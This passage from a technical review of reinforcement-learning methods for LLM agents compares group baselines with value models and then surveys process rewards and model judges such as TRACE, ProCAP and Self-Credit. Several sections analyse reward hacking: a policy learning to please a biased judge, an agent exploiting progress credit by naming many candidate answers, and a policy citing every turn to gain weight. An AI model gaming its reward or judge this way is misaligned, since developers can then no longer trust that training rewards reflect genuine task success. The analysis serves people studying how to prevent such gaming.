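so the sign shows whether the model's errors outweigh the differences it is supposed to detect. In their PPO runs on Sokoban, EV stayed low for about the first 150 steps, while gradients were large and the success rate was unstable. Training the value model alone for 200 steps beforehand made learning faster and steadier, and so did replacing its predictions with the batch average during the first 50 steps. Adding noise to a trained value model lowered performance, which confirms that bad predictions are a cause of bad training and not just a symptom.

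EVPO computes the value model's explained variance (EV) on each task's group of attempts and uses the value model only if EV is positive. Otherwise it subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward. On Sokoban, EVPO reached 60% success, compared with 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. On mathematics it reached 42%, compared with 37% for PPO and 38% for GRPO. These are each method's best scores during training, measured on only 32 test tasks, so the smaller gap on mathematics is uncertain.

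The highest EV a value model can reach depends on the task. In the repair example, the exact values explain none of the variance before the diagnosis and 36% after it, because the rest is luck. A perfect value model's EV, averaged over the four turns, is only 0.18. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains tool-using models with PPO, reports EVs of 0.76 and 0.79 at the end of training on trajectories held out from the value model. These may be higher only because its tasks differ more in difficulty.

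For the same reason, EV measured within a single task gives a fairer comparison with GRPO's group mean than EV measured over a mixed batch. Constant errors also don't affect EV, so a model whose predictions are all 0.3 too low gets the same EV as one without that error. Plotting the average prediction and average score by position in the response would show this error, as well as the upward slope that Yuan and colleagues found.

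Even a real improvement in EV may not improve the policy. In the *T1* project's smaller test runs, a higher learning rate for the value model made EV positive sooner, but the reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues concluded that the reward was the limiting factor, because nearly every attempt at the hard tasks scored zero, and a value model that predicts those zeros accurately gives no credit for partial progress.

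## Choosing between a group baseline and a value model

Whether a value model is worth the extra memory and compute depends on how well a policy trained with it performs compared with one trained by GRPO on the same tasks. Few published experiments test this directly, and most of those also change other parts of the training besides the baseline.

### Short and long reasoning

DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO in an appendix to the later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its first reasoning model. It used each method to train DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on MATH. The model is a mixture of experts with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but came close to it with λ at 1.

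The gap therefore came mostly from λ. A near-tie at λ = 1 also follows from the formulas, because both methods then subtract a baseline from the final score. In a group of eight repair attempts, the average score of the other seven estimates the 0.5 success rate with a typical error of √(0.25/7) = 0.19. That error raises the spread of the score minus the baseline only from 0.50 to 0.53, so even a perfect prediction for the prompt would reduce the spread only slightly, and predictions for later states add only a modest gain.

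DeepSeek kept GRPO because PPO needed a second network similar in size to the policy, and extra tuning to reach the same result. It also argues that long reasoning makes values hard to predict, since the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote. Revision leaves less to predict too, because if the policy usually catches its own mistakes, a mistake barely lowers the chance of success and so has a true advantage close to zero.

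Other teams got different results with similar methods. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, describes two projects that used PPO with λ = 1. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found it stable, and the Logic-RL team found that it clearly beat GRPO. In *R-Search* (2025), which trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool, GRPO generally did better than PPO, especially with the larger model and on questions that need several searches. The paper attributes this to PPO's value model, which was unstable early on and needed a warm-up phase.

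The strongest result for value models in long reasoning comes from ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025), which adds seven changes to PPO. Starting from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO and 5 for plain PPO. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60 to 61. The researchers also removed each change in turn:

| Removed from VAPO | AIME 2024 score | Needs a value model? |
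|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | |
| Value pretraining (50 steps) | 11 | Yes |
| Separate λ for the value model's targets | 33 | Yes |
| λ that depends on response length | 45 | Yes |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 | No |
| Loss averaged over tokens | 53 | No |
| Extra loss that imitates correct answers | 54 | No |
| 16 attempts per task instead of one | 55 | No |

Using a value model without pretraining gave far worse results than using no value model. The row for separate λ also shows that a pretrained value model still does badly when its training targets lose the final score over long distances, which the earlier VC-PPO experiments did not show.

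VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO overstates what the value model contributed. DAPO has no imitation loss, and without that loss VAPO scored 54, four points ahead. On a benchmark of 30 problems, four points is about one problem. The comparison could also err in the other direction, because DAPO uses dynamic sampling and VAPO's seven changes do not include it. VAPO matched DAPO's score in 60% of the training steps, but it also had to train a second network at each step.

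VAPO does rely on its value model to divide credit. For a response of l tokens, it sets

λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

so λ is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The weight of the final score at the first token is then about e^(−1/α) = e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, whatever the length. Early tokens learn almost entirely from changes in predicted value, and the policy still improved. This is good evidence that value predictions can be useful within a long solution, though it comes from one model and one small benchmark. VC-PPO, which VAPO extends, only tied with GRPO when Shan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with both.

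### A terminal agent with up to 300 tool calls

The *T1* project provides the most detailed evidence for long interactive tasks. Yang and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active at a time, to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal. An attempt can take more than 300 tool calls, but attempts during training averaged about 10 turns at first and 21 later. Before PPO training, the model had already been fine-tuned on successful attempts and solved 49.4% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. After PPO training, it solved 64.0%, about 13 more tasks.

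Each training step used one attempt at each of 512 tasks. The reward was the number of tests passed divided by 20, regardless of how many tests the task had. Passing 10 of 20 tests earns 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1, whereas a pass ratio would give both 0.5. Yang and colleagues gave harder tasks more tests and wanted each test to represent a similar amount of work. The median task has four tests, so solving it completely earns 0.2, less than the 0.5 for passing half the tests in a 20-test task. In smaller runs, this reward led agents to keep lengthening their attempts to pass more tests, but the main run did not show the same uncontrolled growth in length.

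All of this reward arrives at the end, and Yang and colleagues set both γ and λ to 1, so the value model provides a baseline but does little to divide credit between turns. *T1* needs that baseline because it uses a single attempt per task, so there is no group of attempts to compare.

Before the main run, Yang and colleagues trained the value model for one epoch on a separate set of 14,601 tasks. Its explained variance in the main run never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without this preparation, explained variance began at −33.6 and stayed negative for 30 of 58 recorded steps. At −33.6, the variance of the prediction errors is 34.6 times that of the scores, so subtracting the predictions from the scores makes the standard deviation nearly six times as large.

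The two runs also used different tasks and rewards, so their explained variances are hard to compare. When the reward is based on test counts, a value model can explain much of the variation just by identifying which tasks have many tests. An explained variance of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that the model can distinguish good turns from bad ones.

These are the four runs that Yang and colleagues report on Terminal-Bench 2.1:

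| Run | Training tasks | Reward | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO from the base model (43.8%), unprepared value model | 14,601 | Pass or fail | 47.2% at step 30 |
| PPO from the fine-tuned model (49.4%), prepared value model | 37,484, unfiltered | Tests passed | 59.9% at step 70 |
| PPO from the fine-tuned model (49.4%), prepared value model | 15,000, filtered for quality | Tests passed | 56.2% at step 10, 61.8% at step 70, 64.0% at step 110 |
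| GRPO | The same 15,000 | Tests passed | 51.7% at steps 10 and 20 |

Only the last two rows compare the methods. At step 10, PPO solved 50 tasks and GRPO 46. At step 20, PPO led by three to five tasks, though repeated evaluations of one checkpoint vary by up to about three tasks. PPO probably learned faster, but about half of its gain came after step 20, and Yang and colleagues scored no GRPO checkpoint after that. The 14.6-point improvement therefore can't all be credited to the value model. Preparing the value model, at one attempt per task, also took as many attempts as about 29 steps of the main run, and GRPO got nothing to make up for this.

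Dividing by the group's standard deviation may have further disadvantaged GRPO. Suppose half the attempts at a small task score 0.05 and half score 0.10, while the scores for a large task are 0.5 and 1.0. GRPO turns both pairs of scores into −1 and +1, which removes the difference between tasks that the test-count reward was designed to preserve. PPO trained on the raw scores. A fairer test would have subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

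The other runs don't separate the effects of the remaining changes. The reward, the tasks, the starting model and the preparation of the value model all changed between the first and second rows, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experiment that varies the reward alone. Filtering the tasks seems to have helped by less than the gap in final scores, since the filtered run was only two points ahead at step 70. The 64.0% may also be slightly inflated, because it is the best score from checkpoints evaluated every ten steps on the same benchmark.

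### Three objections to groups

Yang and colleagues attribute GRPO's result to three properties of group baselines. One is that groups in which every attempt gets the same score give no signal, and the remaining groups give every token in an attempt the same advantage. Ties are common on hard tasks with a pass-or-fail reward, but scoring by the number of tests passed breaks many of them, and the GRPO run used that scoring. A value model with λ = 1 improves only a little on equal advantages within an attempt.

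Groups also reduce the variety of tasks in each step. With 512 attempts per step, groups of eight cover 64 tasks, while single attempts would cover 512. How much this matters depends on how many tasks remain. VAPO did better with 16 attempts at each of 512 tasks than with one attempt at each of 8,192, even though it had a value model and didn't need groups. But 64 tasks may be too few for a stable update, even if 512 are enough.

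The remaining objection, and the one most specific to long tasks, is that a group's advantages can't be computed until its slowest attempt finishes. This matters only under some training systems.

These objections do not show that a better value model will improve the policy. In *T1*'s smaller test runs, higher explained variance did not lead to higher reward, so Yang and colleagues advise checking separately whether the value model predicts the scores and whether the scores reflect partial progress.

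### Waiting for the slowest attempt

In a synchronous system, grouping attempts adds no delay, because the policy does not update until every attempt in the batch has finished. Grouping does add delay in an asynchronous system, which keeps generating attempts while the policy trains. An ungrouped attempt can be used for training as soon as it ends, but attempts in a group of eight cannot be used until all eight have ended. If 5% of attempts run to the time limit, independently of each other, 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% of groups of eight contain at least one such attempt, as do 56% of groups of 16.

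*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by making one attempt per task and using a value model as the baseline. Its method, SAO, trained stably for about a thousand steps and consistently beat an improved version of GRPO. This evidence is more direct than *T1*'s because the runs were much longer. However, SAO also changes how training handles data from older policies, so removing the groups may not account for all of its advantage over GRPO.

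Slow tasks are still a problem when each task gets a single attempt. The *T1* system starts 560 attempts, trains on the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. In one step it cancelled 48 of 561. The cancelled attempts come disproportionately from the hardest tasks, so the agent trains less on the tasks where it most needs to improve.

Group-based systems can also avoid some waiting. *Neos* (2026), which trains an agent that searches and reasons about images, works on up to twice as many questions as an update needs and cancels or discards the surplus. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a set of open models trained with a variant of GRPO, trains some of them fully asynchronously. When new weights arrive, unfinished attempts continue under the updated policy. This keeps the processors from sitting idle, but one attempt may contain turns from several versions of the policy.

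### The second network

A value model adds proportionally less time when a system spends most of each update generating attempts rather than training. In *Neos*, generating attempts takes 80 to 90 minutes per update and training the policy takes about 6, so a value model that doubled the training time would make each update only about 7% longer. In *T1*, generation takes about 16 minutes per step and training about 41. If the policy and value model need equal time, the value model accounts for roughly 20 of those 41 minutes. *T1* uses about half its processors for generation, and a different split would change these times.

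Memory for the value model is harder to find. In *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter agent model, the policy and the value model take turns on the same 32 GPUs, as they do on *T1*'s processors, while another 16 generate attempts. The training code updates the value model twice for each policy update. It also uses VAPO's formula for λ, but with α = 1.5, so the final score still has a weight of about 0.5 at the first token. Occamy-1.0 therefore depends far less than VAPO on the value model's accuracy.

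*SAPO* (2026) describes several ways to get a value estimate with fewer resources by reusing the policy's own network. Hydra-PPO freezes the main network and trains two small add-ons, one for the policy and one for the value. A variant that uses one add-on for both saves more memory, but training it for one purpose can interfere with the other. POISE predicts the score from the policy's internal activations, although it still relies on comparisons between attempts.

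Single-stream Policy Optimization, which is unrelated to Guo and colleagues' segment method of the same initials, needs neither a group nor a value model. It stores an estimate of the policy's expected score on each task and updates it after each attempt. For the repair agent, a stored estimate of 0.5 would replace the group mean, with only one new attempt per step. But the method gives equal credit to all turns, like GRPO, and its estimate becomes outdated if the policy changes a lot between visits to a task. *SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improves on the method mainly by normalising the advantages according to how many tokens each attempt contributes to the loss. It learned faster than the original on ALFWorld and on mathematics with tools.

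A new value model also needs training before it is useful, and the attempts used for this do not improve the policy. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports that SAO depends on a large amount of value pretraining, and proposes using group-relative training to start the value model instead. A developer could likewise start with groups, train a value model on their scores, and switch to it once its predictions are accurate enough. For a task with a 50% success rate, the value model's prediction for the prompt is more accurate than the average score of the other seven attempts in a group of eight if its typical error is below 0.19. For a group of 16, the threshold is 0.13.

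### What open-weight developers use

Developers of leading open-weight models have not settled on one method. DeepSeek still uses GRPO for its DeepSeek-V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It trains separate experts for different domains with fine-tuning and GRPO, then combines what they have learned in a single model. In the R1 report, DeepSeek explained that it used GRPO because it needs less memory and tuning, which matters even more for a model this large.

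Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO, but according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, it switched to PPO with a value model for GLM-5.2. The agent's tasks ran so long that the team had to divide each attempt into pieces that were hard to average. SemiAnalysis lists SAO among the techniques behind both GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3.

A group baseline is still possible when attempts are divided into pieces. An agent with a full context window can summarise its history and continue from the summary, so one attempt at a task may end up in three pieces and another in seven. Training code could compare the final scores of whole attempts and give every piece its attempt's advantage. But later pieces start from different summaries, some much more promising than others, and a group mean gives them all the same baseline. A value model can give each piece a baseline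 that reflects the summary it starts from.

MiniMax trains its M2 series on long attempts without a value model. It samples several attempts per task and subtracts one baseline per attempt, but also adds rewards along the way, such as for correctly formatted tool calls. Each action gets credit only for rewards that come after it. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 2025, used GSPO, which also compares attempts within a group. *MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, uses a group baseline for long-running search agents because a group baseline needs less memory and avoids unstable value estimates.

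These choices show that both methods can train strong models, but not which is better. The models differ in size, data and rewards, and a large developer may keep a method because its software already supports it. The developers' stated reasons are more informative. They favour group baselines because these use less memory and need less tuning, and value models because some attempts are too long, too uneven or too fragmented to compare easily.

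### When to choose which

A group baseline is the better starting point when attempts are short enough to repeat, the policy solves some but not all of the tasks, and memory is limited. The baseline is measured directly from the current policy's success rate in each group, so it cannot become outdated as the policy improves. The developer also has no λ to tune and no value model to prepare. PPO's poor results with default settings in *DeepSeek-R1* and *VAPO* suggest that a developer without time for tuning would probably do better with GRPO.

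The case for a value model is strongest when attempts take very different amounts of time, training is asynchronous, or each task can be tried only once, as with a live user's request. The developer also needs enough memory, a reward whose scale stays fixed during training, and enough compute to train the value model on λ = 1 targets beforehand. If the aim is to credit individual turns and not just to replace the group baseline, λ for the policy has to be below 1. The value model must then also be able to rank alternative steps from the same state, which is the harder test that Kazemnejad and colleagues used.

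Three trial runs from one checkpoint can settle much of this for a particular task:

- a group baseline without division by the standard deviation,
- PPO with λ = 1,
- PPO with a lower λ for the policy.

All three runs should use the same reward and the same total processor time, including the time spent preparing the value model. If PPO already performs better with λ = 1, the gain comes from a better baseline, more varied tasks or less waiting. If it performs better only with the lower λ, the value model is probably distinguishing useful turns from useless ones. The runs should continue well beyond 20 steps, since about half of *T1*'s improvement came after that point.

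## Letting a model judge the steps

Sampled continuations and value models both estimate a step's value from final scores. A developer can instead have a language model judge the step directly and add that judgement to the outcome reward. This needs few or no extra attempts at the task, and it can separate good work from bad among eight failed repairs that all score zero. But it introduces a second standard of success, which may conflict with the verifier's.

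### Process reward models

A process reward model scores the latest step of a partial solution. Training one requires labelled steps. People can mark each step as right or wrong, but this is slow and they make mistakes. Shao and colleagues put the share of wrong labels at about 20% in PRM800K, a dataset for which Lightman and colleagues (2023) used trained annotators. Alternatively, a developer can have a model continue the solution many times from each step and label the step by how often the continuations succeed. DeepSeekMath trained its reward models on labels of this kind.

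Shao and colleagues fed the step scores into a variant of GRPO. It normalises every step score with the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards:

Âᵢₜ = Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − mean(r)) / std(r), over the steps j that end at or after token t

With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this variant beat the outcome-only version on both benchmarks they used for the comparison.

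Suppose a process reward model scores each turn of the repair with the exact chance of success after it. In the eight attempts, the turns with diagnosis A then get:

| | Read | Diagnose A | Patch | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Normalised score | 0 | +1.15 | +1.15 | +1.15 |
| Advantage | +3.46 | +3.46 | +2.31 | +1.15 |

With diagnosis B, the advantages are the same numbers with a minus sign. The advantages no longer depend on luck in the tests, so the good diagnosis in the failed fourth attempt gets +3.46. But the sum also rewards the agent for every turn it spends in a promising state. After diagnosis A, a pointless second report would add roughly another +1.15 to the advantage of every earlier turn, and after diagnosis B the agent would do best to stop early.

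DeepSeek later decided against process reward models, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Their correctness is also hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a trained reward model leads to reward hacking, where the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task better, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek still found these models useful for picking the best of several finished answers.

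The first reason is weaker for agents, because their work is already divided into turns. The third reason applies to any learned judge. DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. It needed a trained preference model for general requests, but used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Adding a score without changing the goal

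Potential-based shaping, a technique from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), removes the incentive to linger. The developer chooses a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state, and rewards the change in it. Without discounting, the added reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole attempt, these changes add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ is zero at every end state, the total is −Φ(start), which is the same for every attempt at the task. The changes therefore don't affect which policy is best, however inaccurate Φ is.

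Suppose the potential for the repair agent is a model's estimate of the chance of success. The model is right about the diagnoses but overrates patch X and underrates patch Y. After diagnosis A, it estimates the chance at 0.9 with patch X and 0.7 with patch Y, when both should be 0.8.

| | Read | Diagnose A | Patch | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 (X, passes): added reward | 0 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
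| Attempt 1: total reward from this turn on | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Attempt 4 (Y, fails): added reward | 0 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Attempt 4: total reward from this turn on | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

The undeserved +0.1 for patch X does no lasting harm, because it is subtracted again at the report. But the good diagnosis in attempt 4 still ends up with −0.5, because each turn is credited with the total from that turn onwards, which is R − Φ(s), as in PPO at λ = 1. Crediting each turn only with its own change, as λ = 0 does, would give the diagnosis its +0.3, but the error at the patch would then stay in the update and the guarantee would no longer hold.

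Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a closely related result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* Using the advantages of any policy μ as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, because the advantages summed over an attempt by another policy π average J(π) − J(μ), and J(μ) does not depend on π. The corresponding potential is μ's value function. They also prove that using the action values Q as step rewards can produce a worse policy.

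### Judging actions in hindsight

A model can judge an action more easily once it knows how the attempt ended. Bayes' rule connects this hindsight to the value of the action:

P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = P(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

The repair agent chooses diagnosis A half the time, but A appears in 80% of successful attempts. The ratio on the right is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Multiplying this ratio by 0.5, the value before the diagnosis, gives the correct action value of 0.8.

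Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this idea in a method called HCAPO. They put the successful final state into the policy's prompt and recompute the probability of each action the agent took. The resulting ratio ρ multiplies the attempt's discounted return, and the advantage becomes

Â = GRPO advantage + ω · (ρR − mean(ρR)) / std(ρR)

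where R now includes the discount, and the mean and standard deviation come from the group. In successful attempts, a mask sets the second term to zero if it is negative.

Computing ρ exactly would require dividing by the action's probability without hindsight. HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight probability of all actions in the same attempt. An action that the model would always predict can therefore get a high ratio even if knowing the outcome didn't make the action more likely.

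Exact ratios would not fix all the misleading credit either. Without discounting and with ω = 1, the diagnoses in the eight repair attempts get:

| Attempts | Diagnosis | Score | GRPO | HCAPO with exact ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | 1 | +1 | +2.27 |
| 4 | A | 0 | −1 | −1.87 |
| 5 | B | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 6–8 | B | 0 | −1 | −1.87 |

HCAPO separates good diagnoses from bad ones among the successful attempts. But in a failed attempt R is zero, so ρR is zero for every action, and the good diagnosis in attempt 4 gets as much blame as a bad one.

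Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld and WebShop. The success rates in per cent are averages over three seeds:

| Task and model | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |

HCAPO beats GRPO by a wide margin, but its lead over GiGPO is mostly about a point or less. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from the GiGPO paper, using the version of GiGPO that divides by the standard deviation. The version without that division did slightly better than HCAPO on WebShop with the larger model. Spreading HCAPO's credit over neighbouring turns raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 96.9% on ALFWorld. The hindsight calculation takes only about 8.3% of training time because the model just rescores existing text.

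During training, SWEET-RL (2025) instead gives a value model the reference solution, which the policy never sees. For the repair agent, the value model could compare each diagnosis with the known fix and rate A above B without waiting for many noisy test results. The policy doesn't need the value model after training, so the agent can be used without a reference solution. But a reference solution shows only one route to success, and a value model that relies on it too heavily may undervalue other good routes.

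### Measuring progress towards a known answer

When a task has a short correct answer, a model can measure progress without giving an opinion. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train search agents this way. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript and computes how likely the correct answer is. With ℓₖ as the average log-probability per token of that answer after k calls, the credit for the next call is

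δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁), with dₖ = −ℓₖ + 0.1

d measures how far the model is from predicting the answer, and halving it gives a credit of log 2 = 0.69. Because of the logarithm, the same absolute reduction gives more credit when the model is already close to predicting the answer. If −ℓ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the credit is 0.41, compared with 0.02 for a fall from 5.1 to 5.0.

A search often finds a useful link without revealing anything, and the likelihood rises only when the agent opens the page. So TRACE gives each call a weighted average of its own change and the next two, with weights in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.64. If opening the page halves d and the calls around it change nothing, the search gets a credit of 0.23 and the opening gets 0.28. The last three calls also receive an extra share of the outcome advantage. The turn credit has a weight of 0.2 in the final advantage.

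The one-step credits add up to log(d₀/d_T), where T is the number of calls, so useless searches add no credit. The method lacks the full guarantee of potential-based shaping because the potential at the end is not fixed. An agent that gathers the right evidence and then answers wrongly keeps the credit. Tao and colleagues want this, but it adds a second goal besides answering correctly. The agent may also be able to exploit the credit, for example by naming many candidate answers in a search query so that the correct one becomes easier to predict.

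They trained two Qwen3 models on synthetic search questions and compared TRACE with other methods on the same data, tools and outcome reward. The table gives accuracy in per cent on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches in a fixed collection of documents, and the average over that test and three others that use the open web:

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | Average, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Average, 30B |
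|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

On BrowseComp-Plus with the smaller model, plain differences in log-probability gave 32.4% accuracy and the logarithm of the ratio gave 35.5%. Replacing the frozen model with a checkpoint from step 200 made little difference (36.1%). The length of the look-ahead mattered more, and the longest one tested lowered accuracy to 28.9%, below GRPO. These comparisons use single training runs, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence of a real difference.

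Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit long or open-ended outputs. For the repair agent, many patches could pass the tests, so the likelihood of any one patch would be a poor measure of progress. They suggest that progress in running the code might be used instead.

### Labelling turns with a separate judge

A judge that reads the transcript doesn't need a short answer. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCAP*, use a frozen 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model, which sees the task, up to five earlier turns and the turn it has to judge. It assigns labels instead of scores, and fixed rules convert the labels to numbers:

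| Judged quality | Best label | Middle label | Worst label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress: a lasting contribution | +0.5 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Adaptation: correct use of earlier information | +0.3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Compliance: staying within the task's requirements | no limit | at most −0.2 | at most −0.9 |

The rules add the larger of the positive values for progress and adaptation to the lower of the negative ones. Compliance then caps the result, so progress can't make up for breaking a core requirement. Simple programs also detect errors, which cap the credit at −0.1, and identical repeated failures, which cap it at −0.5.

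In one example, an agent must remove a song from every playlist. It deletes the song from one playlist but overlooks another playlist it has already seen. The turn gets +0.5 for progress and −0.6 for misusing information, so its credit q is −0.1. The error rule can be too harsh. In another task, a turn got −0.1 even though its crash revealed a fault in the agent's program.

ProCAP subtracts the group's average credit before adding the result to the GRPO advantage:

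Â = GRPO advantage + λ(q − mean(q)), with λ = 1

The group average weights turns by token count within each attempt and weights all attempts equally, as the GRPO loss does. Suppose all turns are equally long and the judge gives diagnosis B −0.6 and every other repair turn +0.5. The group average is then 0.36, so B gets −0.96 and the other turns get +0.14. These are added to GRPO's advantages, which are ±0.94 with the sample standard deviation that Zhong and colleagues use. The lucky B in attempt 5 falls from +0.94 to −0.03, while the unlucky A in attempt 4 rises only from −0.94 to −0.80. If all eight attempts had failed, the labels would still have distinguished A from B.

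Subtracting the average prevents a mostly positive set of labels from raising the probability of nearly everything the policy wrote. It also prevents long attempts from gaining weight just because they contain more labelled turns. But the average is only a baseline, so subtracting it doesn't correct the judge's errors. The gap between A and B is 1.1 before and after the subtraction, and a mistaken preference would also remain unchanged.

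Zhong and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, on ClawGym (office work, technical tasks and analysis) and on PinchBench, which they kept out of training. These are their overall averages in per cent:

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.3 | 55.2 |
| Graph of shared states | 40.5 | 53.7 |
| TRIAGE | 44.5 | 59.7 |
| ProCAP | 50.4 | 65.1 |

TRIAGE uses the same judge but assigns each turn a single role with a fixed credit. With the smaller model it did worse than GRPO, so even with a capable judge, how its verdicts are converted into credit matters. TRIAGE also used a lower weight and let the judge see later turns, so the separate labels may not explain the whole difference. The graph method, from Wang, Song and colleagues, did worse than GRPO at both sizes, possibly because states rarely match in these tasks.

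ProCAP's gains were largest on AppWorld scenarios, which are sets of related tasks that count only if the agent completes all of them. The larger model completed 59.0% of scenarios with ProCAP and 42.6% with GRPO. Overlooking one requirement fails the whole scenario, and the compliance limit penalises such oversights.

### Whether final scores can teach as much

These results might suggest that long tasks require step-level supervision. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning from final scores is not fundamentally harder. They consider a fixed set of n attempts, each with H steps and a total score. A developer fits a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the rewards in each attempt add up to its score, then trains on these inferred step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated return of any policy π is at most a constant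 times

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(N/δ) / n )

N is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often π takes an action in a given state to how often the policy that collected the data does. Learning from true step rewards also depends on C, so learning from final scores instead adds at most a factor polynomial in H.

The proof assumes that the true step rewards add up to the final score, that the candidates include the true reward function, and that C is finite. A polynomial factor can also be large. If H grows from 4 to 64 and nothing else changes, n has to grow by a factor of 16³ = 4,096 to keep the bound constant. Since this is an upper bound, the n needed in practice may be smaller. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that training a verifier with step labels takes about 6.7 times fewer examples for chains of 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer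 for chains of 100 steps, which is compatible with the theorem.

Coverage is the harder condition for language models to meet. Suppose the data policy makes H two-way choices at random, and the new policy picks the better option 90% of the time. If the state records only the step number, C is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the state contains the whole text so far, as in a language model, the ratios multiply and C is 1.8ᴴ, which is about 10 for four choices and about 2 × 10¹⁶ for 64. Jia and colleagues make the same point about token-level training, where their coverage measure becomes a measure of coverage over whole trajectories.

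They suggest that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms. The theorem fits GRPO poorly because GRPO never infers step rewards from the scores of many different tasks. Step-level judgements could therefore still speed up GRPO considerably, but the theorem counts against the claim that long tasks can't be learned without them.

### When the policy learns to please the judge

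A judge's random errors average out over many attempts, but its consistent errors do not. Suppose patch Y raises the chance of success after diagnosis A from 0.8 to 0.9, but the judge labels X as progress and Y as neutral because X has tidier comments. With a group standard deviation of about 0.5, GRPO's advantage is on average 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 higher for Y, while ProCAP's label is 0.5 higher for X. Training would then teach the agent to prefer X, the worse patch, unless λ were below 0.4.

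Zhong and colleagues found that their judge agreed with another AI's labels 74.2% of the time on 400 turns, but a developer can't tell from this whether the remaining errors are random. The average credit also rose during training, from 0.27 to 0.43 on AppWorld with the smaller model, but a policy that had only learned to get higher scores from the judge would produce the same rise. The scores on held-out tasks are better evidence. Tao and colleagues found that putting too much weight on turn credit can hurt performance, as their largest weight reduced accuracy from 35.6% to 31.1%.

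The temptation is greatest when the policy judges itself. In Yin, Yin and colleagues' *Self-Credit* (2026), a search agent summarises its history whenever its context fills up and cites the turns that mattered. Training gives cited turns more weight, so the policy could simply cite everything. To prevent this, the method looks for similar turns that other attempts in the group cited, and multiplies the GRPO advantage by a weight:

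| Who cites similar turns | Weight in a success | Weight in a failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least two successes, no failures | Largest boost | – |
| Both successes and failures | 1 | 1 |
| At least two failures, no successes | – | Extra penalty |
| No repeated evidence | Ordinary boost | 1 |

The weights never change the sign of an advantage, so the verifier's result still determines whether a turn gets credit or blame. The weights help little when outcomes depend heavily on luck. If every repair attempt cites its diagnosis, A and B each appear in both successes and failures, and the method falls back to equal credit.

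On 83 held-out BrowseComp-Plus questions, Self-Credit reached 47.0% accuracy with Qwen3-32B and 40.6% with Qwen3-8B, averaged over three seeds. A method that also summarises the history but gives equal credit reached 36.9% and 32.1%. Without the comparison across attempts, Self-Credit's accuracy fell to 41.0% and 28.9%, so the smaller model did worse with unchecked citations than with the equal-credit method, which uses no citations. Keeping the comparison but removing the extra penalty for failures caused a larger drop, to 34.9% and 26.5%, and the smaller model then searched excessively without settling on an answer.

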